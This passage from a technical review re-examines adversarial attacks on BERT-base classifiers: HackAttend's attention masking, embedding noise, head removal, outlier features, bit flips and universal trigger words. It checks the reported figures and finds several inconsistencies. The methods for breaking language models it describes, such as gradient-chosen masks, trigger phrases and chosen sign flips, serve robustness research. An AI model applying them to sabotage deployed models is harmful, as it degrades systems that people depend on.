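Attention to "emotional" lowers the loss in this example, so masking it raises the loss most. Masking "inconsistent" would lower the loss and make the classifier more confident in the right answer. An attacker should therefore mask the units with the most negative gradients. The published algorithm takes the "largest" gradients, but a later passage of the same paper refers to ranking by negative gradient. Anyone who reimplements HackAttend from the description alone could easily get the sign wrong.

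Ranking by attention weight does not use g. When Liong and colleagues tried it on ReClor, the attack still succeeded on every item but needed an average of 22.8 queries instead of 7.3. This fits with *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), which found that large attention weights in fine-tuned BERT-base models often contributed little to the prediction. In one inference example, the separator markers had relatively large attention weights but hardly any influence on the answer.

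### One film review

In the paper's example, the classifier correctly labelled the SST-2 sentence "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as negative. HackAttend masked the unit through which "a" attends to "emotional" in the tenth head of the second layer. In that head, the attention of "a" shifted towards "inconsistent", and the classifier's label changed to positive.

If BERT's vocabulary has an entry for each of these words, the sentence has eight tokens, including the full stop and the two markers. The matrix then has 64 units, and 1% of that is 0.64 of a unit, so the program must round up in such cases or always mask at least one unit.

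Liong and colleagues explain the flip by saying that "emotional" supplies an emotional cue and that the mask diverts the model to a less informative word. This is hard to accept, because "inconsistent" is the word that makes the review negative, so more attention to it should, if anything, have helped. A change in the second layer also passes through ten more layers before the output, and by then the vector for "a" may have little to do with the two words that label the masked unit. The example shows that masking one unit out of 9,216 can flip the classification of this sentence, but it doesn't show why.

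### Success rates on the four benchmarks

In the table, "masks allowed" is the number of heads the program could try. Queries are averages over all attacked items, including failures, and count only tests of a finished mask. "Masked units" is the Hamming distance that Liong and colleagues report, which is the average number of mask entries changed per altered matrix.

| Benchmark | Masks allowed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Queries | Masked units |
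|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 144 | 64.7% | 98.9% | 0.7% | 18.6 | 611.4 |
| DREAM | 36 | 64.7% | 91.2% | 5.7% | 11.2 | 618.2 |
| HellaSwag | 144 | 39.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 8.8 | 1,222.2 |
| HellaSwag | 36 | 39.6% | 96.7% | 1.3% | 7.1 | 1,232.8 |
| ReClor | 144 | 51.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.3 | 2,151.3 |
| ReClor | 36 | 51.8% | 99.6% | 0.2% | 6.5 | 2,153.7 |
| SST-2 | 144 | 93.9% | 27.4% | 67.8% | 123.6 | 9.3 |
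| SST-2 | 36 | 93.9% | 10.2% | 83.8% | 34.1 | 9.5 |

On ReClor, HackAttend overturned all 259 of the classifier's correct answers. The paper's abstract reports a 98% success rate for masks of 1%. That figure fits the three multiple-choice tasks but not SST-2, where nearly three-quarters of the correct answers stayed correct under all 144 masks. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment classification relies less on attention.

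The benchmarks also rank in the opposite order from what word replacement would suggest for sentiment, since TextFooler overturned 87% of BERT-base's correct answers on MR, the dataset behind SST-2. So a classifier can be fairly stable under changes to its attention and still change its answer when a program edits the words in its input.

### Random masks do much of the damage

HackAttend gets up to 144 attempts at each item, so part of its success could come from the number of attempts. To measure this, Liong and colleagues replaced the gradient ranking, the ranking of layers and heads, or both, with random choices. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets. The rows with a random choice are averages over three seeds.

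| How units are chosen | How heads are ordered | DREAM | HellaSwag | ReClor | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 61.7% (76.4) | 88.4% (39.9) | 77.9% (61.2) | 0.6% (143.4) |
| Random | By importance | 64.6% (65.8) | 88.8% (33.5) | 77.6% (47.4) | 0.6% (143.6) |
| By gradient | Random | 98.9% (20.0) | 99.9% (8.3) | 100.0% (5.5) | 27.3% (124.8) |
| By gradient | By importance | 98.9% (18.6) | 99.9% (8.8) | 100.0% (7.3) | 27.4% (123.6) |

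Random masks alone would leave a robust accuracy of about 25% on DREAM, 11% on ReClor and 5% on HellaSwag. The last two are far below chance. HackAttend's 99.9% success rate on HellaSwag is less impressive given that random masks, which use no gradients, would reach 88.4%. On SST-2, nearly all the successes depend on the gradients.

If every right answer on ReClor were equally fragile, an independent chance of about 1% of flipping under each random mask would produce the 77.9%, and the average attack would take about 75 queries. The actual average was 61, so fragility probably varies a good deal between answers, with some flipping almost at once and others hardly ever.

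The same arithmetic reconciles HackAttend's results with an apparently conflicting one from Michel and colleagues, who removed single heads from a BERT-base classifier for MultiNLI and saw little change in accuracy for most of them. They removed the same head for every test item and measured the average effect, so answers that became wrong could be offset by others that became right. HackAttend searches for the worst head for each item separately and counts only the answers that become wrong.

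Ranking the layers and heads barely helps the attack. When the attack used gradients, ranking saved 1.4 queries on DREAM and 1.2 on SST-2, and made the attack slightly slower on HellaSwag and ReClor. Ranking also takes classifier runs that the query counts leave out, 12 to rank the layers and another 12 to rank the heads in each layer that the search visits. ReClor's average of 7.3 queries cannot include these 24 or more runs, so the total is at least 32 runs, counting the initial gradient computation. A tester could skip the ranking, try heads in random order, and get the same success rate with less work.

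The omission also affects the paper's comparison with word-replacement attacks. Among the first 100 successes on SST-2, HackAttend averaged 67.2 queries, compared with 92.5 for TextFooler and 40.0 for BERT-Attack. With the ranking runs added, HackAttend would need roughly 150. On ReClor, it would still need fewer queries than either word-replacement attack.

### Smaller masks

Liong and colleagues repeated the full-scale attack with the limit lowered from 1% to 0.1% and 0.01%. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the reported number of masked units.

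| Limit | DREAM | HellaSwag | ReClor | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% (611.4) | 99.9% (1,221.2) | 100.0% (2,151.3) | 27.4% (9.3) |
| 0.1% | 91.2% (62.4) | 98.9% (121.6) | 100.0% (213.3) | 6.4% (1.1) |
| 0.01% | 72.7% (5.7) | 92.5% (11.5) | 84.9% (19.4) | 6.4% (1.0) |

The two lower rows for SST-2 describe practically the same attack. A sentence of 25 tokens has 625 units, and 0.01% of that is 0.06 of a unit, yet the program masked one. It must always mask at least one unit, although the paper doesn't mention this minimum. Masking that one chosen unit flipped 6.4% of the correct answers, more than ten times as many as masking about ten random units did.

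In these runs, the gap in success between tasks doesn't appear to simply reflect larger masks. A 1% limit lets the program mask many more units in a long ReClor question than in a short film review, but the multiple-choice classifiers were much easier to disturb even when the masks were of similar size. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of HellaSwag items with 11.5 masked units and on 72.7% of DREAM items with 5.7. On SST-2, it succeeded on 27.4% of items with 9.3 masked units.

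Smaller masks took more queries to find. On ReClor, the average rose from 7.3 at 1% to 15.9 at 0.1% and 40.7 at 0.01%.

### Which layers were most vulnerable

Liong and colleagues counted the layers in which successful masks occurred. On DREAM, HellaSwag and ReClor, these were mostly upper layers, especially the twelfth. On SST-2, the successful masks were spread fairly evenly across layers. Liong and colleagues attribute the twelfth layer's sensitivity to its role in handling long-range dependencies and the overall context.

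The pattern that Liong and colleagues found could have a simpler explanation than a special role for the twelfth layer in handling context. For long inputs, the nominal 1% limit barely restricts masking in that layer. The classifier reads only the classification marker's vector after the last layer, so in the twelfth layer only one row of each attention matrix can affect the answer, the row that sets what the marker draws on. All the other rows have a gradient of exactly zero, so ranking units by gradient puts that row's units first. For an input of n tokens, the row has n units, while the limit allows n²/100 to be masked in each matrix. With 125 tokens, the limit is 156 units, enough to mask the whole row. At the average HellaSwag length, it allows 75 of the row's 87 units to be masked, and at the average DREAM length, 57 of 75. On SST-2, it allows only six of 25.

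Hao and colleagues' results make this more plausible. In their classifiers, almost all of the marker's connections to other tokens in the last layer contributed positively to the prediction, so an attack that can remove most of them in a head should substantially harm the prediction.

The count of successes is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability because the search stops at the first mask that works. This biases the count toward layers the program searches early, since masks in later layers might have worked on the same item. Running the attack on each layer separately would remove this bias.

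An earlier study from the same group, *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (2022), came to the opposite conclusion about layers. Wu, Ding and colleagues trained BERT together with an adversary that learned which attention units to mask, with a penalty for each masked unit. The adversary masked the largest share of units in the bottom layers, and the share fell at almost every layer towards the top. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the bottom layers are more vulnerable. Their explanation is that the tokens' vectors become more alike as they pass through the network, so which token attends to which matters less in the upper layers.

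The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because masking share and success rate measure different things. In a classification task, only one row per head in the last layer affects the answer, so an adversary penalized for every unit it masks has no reason to mask more, however sensitive that row is. This would give the twelfth layer a low share in Wu and colleagues' count and a high success rate in HackAttend's. It doesn't explain the steady decline in masking share through the middle layers, where every row can still affect the answer. Wu and colleagues' adversary also masked all the layers at once during training, while HackAttend attacks a finished classifier, and neither study settles which layers are weakest.

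### More masked units than the limit allows

The numbers of masked units reported for the three multiple-choice tasks are too large. Liong and colleagues define the attention matrix over the non-padding tokens of an input. With inputs cut at 128 tokens, the largest matrix has 16,384 units, so a 1% mask cannot exceed 164 units.

| Benchmark | Mean length in tokens | 1% of a matrix of that length | 1% for the longest input | Reported |
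|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 30.3 | 9.3 |
| DREAM | 75.3 | 56.7 | 163.8 | 611.4 |
| HellaSwag | 86.7 | 75.2 | 163.8 | 1,222.2 |
| ReClor | 125.1 | 156.5 | 163.8 | 2,151.3 |

The SST-2 figure is reasonable. Long sentences raise the average of the squares, and 9.3 units correspond to a matrix of about 30 tokens. The other three figures are 11 to 16 times too high for inputs of average length.

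Adding up the masks for all the answer options does not explain the gap, since three options of 128 tokens would allow at most 492 units and four would allow 655. Adding up the 12 heads of a layer does not explain it either. That would allow at most 1,966 units for a single ReClor option, and it would make the SST-2 figure far higher than it is.

A mistake in computing the limit comes closer to explaining the reported sizes. If the program counted the tokens of all the options together and squared the total, the limit would be about 510 units for DREAM, 1,203 for HellaSwag and 2,504 for ReClor, with no change for SST-2. These limits roughly match, but the explanation does not fit ReClor. To get 2,151 units this way, the attacked questions would have to average at most 116 tokens per option. Those questions make up 52% of the set, so the rest would have to average about 135 tokens, which exceeds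 the cap of 128. The paper's appendix gives only the fine-tuning settings, which confirm the cap, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

The paper's main evidence that the changes are small is its "1%" figure, but the actual share depends on what the reported counts cover. If they refer to the matrix for one option, the attack masked about 11% of it on DREAM, 16% on HellaSwag and 14% on ReClor. If they cover all the options together, the share was between 3% and 4%.

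The main result holds either way. At the 0.1% setting, the reported counts are 1.1% to 1.6% of one average matrix, and the success rates are still 91.2%, 98.9% and 100%. A cautious reader can treat these as results for masks of about 1%.

### Whether the masks accumulate

The paper also leaves unclear what happens to a mask that fails. The program could restore the head before trying the next one, so that each query tests a change to a single head. Or it could leave the old mask in place, so that by the hundredth query it has altered 100 heads. The second version would be a much stronger attack, and "1%" would then describe the change to each head the program had reached, not to just one head.

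The wording supports both readings. The algorithm builds a mask for one head at each step and does not say that earlier masks stay on. Liong and colleagues also note that allowing the program to use 12 layers and heads does not mean it perturbs them all at once. But they average the number of masked units over the "perturbed" matrices, which would be strange if there were only ever one. They also suggest that ranking by attention weight may require "perturbing more SA [self-attention] matrices", as though the changes added up.

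The results suggest that the program masks heads separately, restoring each one before masking the next. If so, a full-scale attack tests the same 144 masks in any order, so the order can change the number of queries but not the success rate. In the experiments with random order, the success rates stayed at 98.9%, 99.9% and 100%, and the two rates on SST-2 were 27.3% and 27.4%. If the masks accumulated, different orders would pass through different combinations of heads, and some items should flip in one order but not in another. This evidence is not conclusive, because accumulating masks would still end with all 144 heads masked in every order, and most successes might depend on that final combination.

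The masked-unit counts are little help in choosing between the two readings. On ReClor the count is 2,151.3 whether the attack takes an average of 5.5, 7.3 or 22.8 queries. The count therefore can't be a running total over all the masked heads, but an average per head would stay the same under both readings.

### Smaller inconsistencies

On SST-2, a clean accuracy of 93.9% and a success rate of 27.4% imply a robust accuracy of 68.2%, not the reported 67.8%. The half-scale run has a similar gap, with 84.3% implied and 83.8% reported. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

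A second inconsistency is that the ReClor run at 0.1% has a success rate of 100% in the experiment on mask size but 99.6% in a later table that compares the ordinary classifier with defended ones, including the group's own S-Attend. The half-scale run at 1% also has a rate of 99.6%. On DREAM, the half-scale run at 1% and the full-scale run at 0.1% both have a rate of 91.2%. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied a figure from the wrong run.

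A successful attack took an average of 0.7 seconds on DREAM and 0.6 on ReClor but 23.8 on SST-2, even though SST-2 has the shortest inputs. Each query took about 0.35 seconds on SST-2 and 0.05 on DREAM. The SST-2 time may include failed attacks, which would explain the difference. There were about 2.65 failures per success, each using 144 queries, and dividing 23.8 seconds by the queries from both successful and failed attacks gives 0.05 seconds per query, the same as on DREAM. If so, the SST-2 time is not comparable with the times for TextFooler and BERT-Attack, unless those include failures too.

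### Checks for anyone repeating the test

Liong and colleagues have released their code, so a tester can answer the open questions by recording the mask at every query. The record should show how many units are off in each head and for each option, and whether any earlier mask is still in place.

Masks that cover a whole row also need checking. This could easily happen in the last layer if the program ranked gradients by size and ignored their sign. If every score in the row is minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and has no defined result, which could make a classifier appear to change its answer. Many programs avoid this by adding a large negative number, such as −10,000, instead. But adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so the mask would have no effect and the classifier would look robust.

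The November 2026 study *Deneb-Vritra* includes checks that would catch most such faults. Like HackAttend, it sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity in an encoder, a model that turns text into vectors as BERT does. Before using the modified attention code, the researchers compared it with the standard code on 48 items. The output scores differed by at most 0.00006, and the predicted answers were all the same. The researchers also checked that the attention weights in every row added up to 1, a test that an undefined row would fail.

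## Disturbing embeddings, heads, hidden features and weights

Experiments on other parts of BERT-base suggest that a well-chosen perturbation can break the model wherever it is applied, so HackAttend's success probably doesn't mean that attention is unusually fragile. The experiments also show that BERT-base tolerates a great deal of untargeted damage.

The BERT experiments used tasks from GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests that includes SST-2 and MultiNLI. GLUE has no tests like DREAM or ReClor, so the experiments did not cover dialogue or logical reasoning, where HackAttend did far more damage than on SST-2.

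### Noise on word embeddings

An attacker cannot change a word by 1%, but can change the 768 numbers of its embedding by as little as they like. Projected gradient descent does this in small steps, each of which moves every number in the direction that raises the classifier's loss:

X_{t+1} = Clip_ε(X_t + α · sign(∇_X J(θ, X_t, y)))

X_t holds the embeddings of all the tokens after t steps, J is the loss for the correct label y under the model's weights θ, and α is the step size. Clip_ε keeps each number within ε of its original value. With α = 0.004 and ε = 0.010, a number that starts at 0.040 and has a positive gradient throughout goes to 0.044, then 0.048, then stops at 0.050.

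Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, give this step for BERT but write it as a change to the tokens. A token's number is an arbitrary label, so the step makes sense only for embeddings. Their attack must also produce altered text, so its success rates don't measure the effect of the noise alone.

Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them: a 25-token sentence has 25 × 768 = 19,200 embedding values. If the loss were linear in these values and the gradients were normally distributed, one gradient-guided step would raise the loss by about 110 times as much as a step of the same size with random signs typically changes it. The guided step has a larger effect because all its changes raise the loss, instead of mostly cancelling out as random changes do.

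A perturbed embedding usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so a successful attack need not correspond to any text. Comparing tasks at the same ε also needs care, because a 125-token passage has five times as many values to disturb as a 25-token sentence. Training methods such as FreeLB also add this kind of noise to embeddings.

### Removing whole heads

Removing a head sets its output to zero for every input. Michel and colleagues found that most single heads in a MultiNLI classifier can be removed with little loss of accuracy. They also tested one layer at a time, removing all but the best of its 12 heads. The largest loss of accuracy was 0.96 points, in the ninth layer, and none of the 12 changes in accuracy was statistically significant.

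To remove heads from all layers together, they ranked them by importance:

I_h = average over items of |Att_h(x)ᵀ ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

Here Att_h(x) is the output of head h on item x, and L is the loss. They removed the least important heads first, 10% at a time. The MultiNLI classifier could lose 40% of its heads, or about 58 of 144, before its accuracy noticeably fell. The classifiers for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) could lose 50%. The SST-2 classifier could lose 60%, which fits Liong and colleagues' suggestion that sentiment classification relies less on attention.

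That order of removal protects the classifier, so the results are weak evidence about random removal. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that BERT still does well on GLUE tasks after whole components are removed at random, as long as the share removed is small.

Hao and colleagues tried the opposite order. They scored each attention unit by its attribution, which combines its weight with its effect on the prediction:

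Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

A is the layer's attention weights, A_h is the part for head h, F is the model's output for a label, and ⊙ multiplies matching cells. The integral averages the gradient as attention in the layer rises from zero to its actual level, and the program approximates it in 20 steps.

Removing the two highest-scoring heads in each layer, 24 in all, made accuracy collapse. Keeping only those 24 and removing the other 120 gave an accuracy of nearly 97%. This is higher than the intact classifiers' accuracy on any of the study's four tasks, probably because the ranking used each item's correct label and so kept the heads that favoured the right answer. The result is evidence of how much the choice of heads matters, but this way of choosing them can't be used in deployment, where the correct labels are unknown.

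When Hao and colleagues instead ranked the heads once, using 200 held-out items, a MultiNLI classifier with only 10% of its heads was still about 60% accurate. With Michel and colleagues' ranking, accuracy was about 40%, and chance is 33%. Roughly the same heads were important for MultiNLI, MRPC and RTE (a small inference dataset), but different heads mattered for SST-2.

### Why random removal can be harmless when a chosen mask is not

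Suppose an item has a margin of 0.8, and removing any one head changes the margin by an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If someone removes 24 heads at random, the changes mostly cancel, so the margin typically moves by about 0.2 and the answer stays the same. If they remove the 24 heads that most support the correct answer, every change lowers the margin, which falls by about 1.8, and the answer flips.

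These numbers are invented, and the effects of removing real heads don't simply add up. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) found signs that BERT relies more on its heads when it has fewer feed-forward networks. But the example shows how a classifier can still work after many heads are removed at random, yet fail when an attacker chooses which heads to remove.

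Masking 1% of a head's attention units can do more harm than removing the head. This may be because a masked head still produces a full output, but from other tokens, so it gives later layers misleading information, while a removed head contributes nothing. A tester could check this by applying both changes to the same items.

Random damage is also less harmless when an attacker gets many attempts at each item, as with the random masks on HellaSwag.

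### Two hidden features

Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step. For every token, it shifts and rescales the 768 numbers, or features, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then multiplies each feature by its own learned scaling factor γ and adds a learned bias β. Setting a feature's γ and β to zero removes that feature from the layer's output for every token.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for features whose γ and β were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. The BERT-base model they used has two, numbers 308 and 381. Removing both from all 12 layers changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters (2 features × 2 parameters × 12 layers). The table compares the effect on fine-tuned classifiers with the average effect of removing a random pair of other features, taken over 1,000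 pairs.

| Task | What the model judges | Intact score | Random pair removed | Two outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 92.5 | +0.1 | −20.8 |
| MultiNLI, matched | Inference | 84.1 | +0.3 | −27.9 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.6 | 0.0 | −12.2 |
| RTE | Inference | 61.7 | +0.5 | −10.0 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 87.2 | −1.1 | −8.6 |
| QQP | Whether two questions match | 89.8 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
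| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | 56.8 | −0.5 | −32.3 |
| STS-B | Degree of similarity | 88.8 | 0.0 | −44.1 |

CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so their losses are not comparable with those on the other tasks. Among the tasks scored by accuracy, a smaller loss can still leave the model closer to guessing. RTE lost 10 points and fell to 51.7%, where guessing gets about 50%, while SST-2 lost 20.8 points but kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

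On SST-2, removing these two features lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, nearly as much as the drop of about 26 points under HackAttend. HackAttend could also choose a new mask for every sentence, while Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the same 48 parameters each time. These results are good evidence that attention is not uniquely fragile.

The two features matter for different tasks. Removing only feature 308 lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the CoLA score by 2.2, while removing only 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. Parameter size alone doesn't explain the damage. On BERT's pretraining task of predicting hidden words, removing both outliers raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, but disabling the same number of parameters at the positions with the largest biases raised it only to 3.42.

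BERT can also learn to do without the two outlier features. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both before fine-tuning, the SST-2 score fell by 1.7 points instead of 20.8, and no task's score fell by more than 2.9. The outliers are in different positions in Google's and Hugging Face's copies of BERT-base, so anyone repeating the test would need to locate them again.

### Flipped bits in the weights

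A memory fault can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the effect depends heavily on which bit flips. The usual 32-bit format has one bit for a number's sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its digits. For a weight of 0.05, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by about 0.000000004, and flipping the sign bit makes it −0.05. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which can ruin the whole computation.

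*Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters* (2024) describes earlier work by the same researchers that found one such critical bit in a BERT model that classifies emotion in sentences. The highest exponent bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2, so in models whose weights all lie in that range, a program can repair an error in that bit simply by resetting it to 0.

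*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES) Protection* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) tested two models with BERT-base's architecture but only one bit per weight. Flipping a bit can reverse a weight's sign but cannot make the weight huge. The table shows accuracy after random flips in 10% of the weights, averaged over five trials. "Precision" is the number of bits used for the model's intermediate results.

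| Model and task | Precision | Intact | 10% of weights flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT, QNLI | 8 bits | 91.2% | 50% |
| BinaryBERT, QNLI | 4 bits | 90.6% | 66% |
| BIT, SST-2 | 8 bits | 90% | 78% |
| BIT, SST-2 | 4 bits | 90% | 83% |
| BIT, SST-2 | 1 bit | 85% | 81% |

For BIT, 10% is about 8.5 million weights, so a 12-point drop takes a very large amount of random damage. Because the two tasks used different models, the table cannot show whether QNLI is more fragile than SST-2.

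Here too, a small share of the weights accounts for much of the damage. Gao and colleagues used gradients to find the weights whose reversal would change the loss most. Shielding 5% of the weights from error recovered 28 of the 41 points that the 8-bit BinaryBERT had lost. The most sensitive weights were in the first matrix of the feed-forward network, not in the attention mechanism. That matrix received more errors because it is four times the size of each attention matrix. Size alone does not explain its sensitivity, though, since errors did less harm in the second feed-forward matrix, which is equally large.

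In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) attacked full-precision models by flipping selected weights. The simplest version reverses the signs of the largest weights in the early layers, without running the model or seeing any data. They report that fine-tuned BERT's relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the first ten attack settings, was 75.8% on MRPC, 79.8% on QNLI and 82.4% on SST-2.

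These losses are puzzlingly large. They imply an average accuracy of about 16% on SST-2 and 18% on QNLI, while a classifier that always gave the same answer would get about 50%. Either the flips systematically reversed the answers, or the calculation counts something else, such as runs with no valid output. The results are evidence of serious damage, but the percentages need checking before anyone compares the tasks.

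Chosen faults also do more damage than random ones in larger and newer models. Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of two chosen weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, and its accuracy on 50 mathematics questions fell from 78% to 0%. Reversing 27 random signs left it at 70%. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit is enough to break large language models on SST-2 and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

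Random faults can still do harm, however. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 0.03% of the weight bits in OPT-125M, a text-generating model close to BERT-base in size, in each of 500 trials. Most trials barely affected the model, but 26 made its text predictions drastically worse. An average over a few trials could easily miss failures that occur about once in 20.

### From internal signals back to trigger words

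An attacker who can only submit text cannot use any of these disturbances directly. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier can study its internal signals to find words that fool it, called triggers, and then insert the same triggers into many texts.

Hao and colleagues took the token pairs with the highest attributions from 3,000 inputs and inserted them as triggers into other inputs at the same relative positions. Each trigger had fewer than five tokens. In one MultiNLI contradiction, the pairs with the highest attributions were "floods" and "ice", and "Iowa" and "Florida". Adding these four words to other sentence pairs made BERT-base classify them as contradictions. The table shows accuracy on each class before and after adding the strongest trigger against that class, and the average drop over the top three triggers.

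| Task | True class | Before | Strongest trigger | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 82.9% | 0.8% | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 84.9% | 34.2% | 46.3 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 82.0% | 34.8% | 37.5 |
| SST-2 | Positive | 92.8% | 55.0% | 31.1 |
| SST-2 | Negative | 91.8% | 72.2% | 17.0 |
| MRPC | Same meaning | 90.3% | 29.4% | 57.5 |
| MRPC | Different meaning | 72.9% | 51.9% | 17.6 |
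| RTE | Entailment | 72.6% | 9.6% | 61.0 |
| RTE | Not entailment | 65.7% | 59.5% | 4.1 |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. Hao and colleagues give 80.0 for MultiNLI entailment and 12.3 for RTE items without entailment, but the averages calculated from their accuracies are 81.0 and 4.1. The 12.3 is the sum of the three drops, not their average.

Hao and colleagues attribute the weakness of the entailment class to the models' reliance on matching words. Another possible reason is that the triggers change the right answer. The trigger that cut accuracy on MultiNLI entailment to 0.8% adds "with" and "math" to the hypothesis, the second sentence of the pair. If "a kid is running" gains a mention of maths, it may no longer follow from the premise. Extra words can spoil an entailment or a paraphrase this way but rarely create one, so changes to the right answer would produce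 the same lopsided results. On SST-2, Hao and colleagues excluded openly emotional words, yet one trigger against positive reviews was "offers little", which is still a criticism.

Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, searched for triggers made of words that move a hidden layer's output as far as possible, then kept those that changed the most predictions. This search needs no labels. They put the trigger at the front of the input. The table gives the share of BERT-base's predictions that changed, with the last column showing results for an older method that searches by the effect on the model's final output.

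| Dataset | Hidden layer, 1 token | Hidden layer, up to 3 | Hidden layer, up to 6 | Final output, up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 27.0% | 44.6% | 49.0% | 50.8% |
| MultiNLI | 10.2% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| QNLI | 23.2% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| MRPC | 9.3% | 69.0% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| RTE | 4.2% | 8.5% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

These figures count every changed prediction, including those that go from wrong to right, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. A trigger that forced every answer into one class would change about half of the predictions on SST-2 and QNLI, whose two classes are roughly equal in size. The figures for those tasks level off at about half. The figure for MRPC can reach 70% because about two-thirds of its pairs have the same label.

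Performance on RTE barely changed here, although Hao and colleagues had cut its entailment accuracy by 61 points. A trigger at the front of the input is in the premise, where extra words are less likely to stop the hypothesis from following. This may explain the gap, but the two studies also used different triggers and measures.

Tsymboi and colleagues searched inside the model for trigger words and found that these tended to be strongly associated with one label in the training data. For BERT on SST-2, they included "worst", "stupid" and "crap". Putting those words in front of a favourable review may well make the review itself unfavourable. Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that triggers can change the true label but did not measure how often this happens.

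Hidden-layer triggers did no better than older triggers against the model that produced them, but they transferred better to other models. Three-token triggers made on ALBERT changed 53.5% of BERT's MRPC predictions, compared with 22.8% for the older method, and the average gain across models and datasets was 9.3 points. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because its program could test the best trigger from each layer on the new target model and keep the most effective one, while the older method had only one trigger.

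## Why failure rates differ across tasks

BERT-base's weakest task depends on the attack. HackAttend, which masks attention, overturned 27% of its correct answers on SST-2 and 99% on DREAM. TextFooler, which replaces words, overturned 87% on MR, the film-review dataset SST-2 is based on, and 70% on DREAM. Jin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both obtained the 87% figure, but the 70% figure comes only from Liong and colleagues. No ranking of tasks from robust to fragile fits both attacks, so an explanation that works for one may fail for the other. The order changes again under strict rules for altering text.

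### Keywords and long-range attention

Liong and colleagues suggest that a sentiment classifier relies on local keywords, while questions about stories, dialogues and arguments need attention to connect distant parts of the text. A HackAttend mask hides one word from another in a single head, and the other 143 heads can still carry the information, so a prediction that depends on one strong word should stay the same. Replacing that word should do much more harm, because every head then receives the replacement. This explanation fits both results for film reviews. BERT-Attack could also flip the classification of long reviews by changing a handful of words, and Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on only a few words in such texts.

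Tests that change the input without targeting the model's weak points give some support. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) made eight kinds of such changes to the GLUE test items. The table shows BERT-base's results for six of these changes. Each number is the score on the changed items divided by the score on the originals, so 1.00 means no loss.

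| Change | CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | STS-B | QQP | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Verbs removed | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Words swapped | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Last word removed | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Irrelevant words added | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
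| 10% of characters changed | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Changing word order barely affects the SST-2 classifier. Character changes that make words unrecognisable harm it most, as we would expect if it relied on keywords. But changing word order does little harm on any task except CoLA, so this insensitivity is not specific to sentiment classification.

CoLA's large drop is also less alarming than it looks, because the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and removing the verb usually makes it ungrammatical. A classifier that then changes its answer is right but is scored as wrong. Removing nouns can likewise change how similar two sentences are, which is what STS-B measures. SST-2 appears robust partly because most edits don't change a review's sentiment.

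The keyword explanation fits ReClor less well. BERT-base can get most of its score from the answer options alone, so many of its right answers probably come from the wording of those options and not from connecting distant parts of the passage. Those answers should be fairly stable if masks mainly destroyed long-range connections, but HackAttend overturned all of them.

Differences in cue strength could plausibly explain the failure rates. The cues in ReClor's options may be faint, such as a slightly greater length, while "charming" in a film review is a strong cue. This explanation depends on the strength of the evidence, and so on the classifier's margins, rather than on the distance between words. A direct test of distance would mask equal numbers of units between nearby tokens and between distant ones. If long-range attention is the weak point, the distant masks should do more harm than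 the nearby ones on DREAM and ReClor, but not on SST-2.

### Input length and the size of the mask

HackAttend's limit is a percentage, so it can mask more units in a long input. But in Liong and colleagues' runs with smaller masks, the gap between tasks was large even when similar numbers of units were masked. The last column below gives a second measure of that gap, the average number of masks tried per item divided by the success rate. It is useful because the success rate can't rise above 100%, however fragile the answers are.

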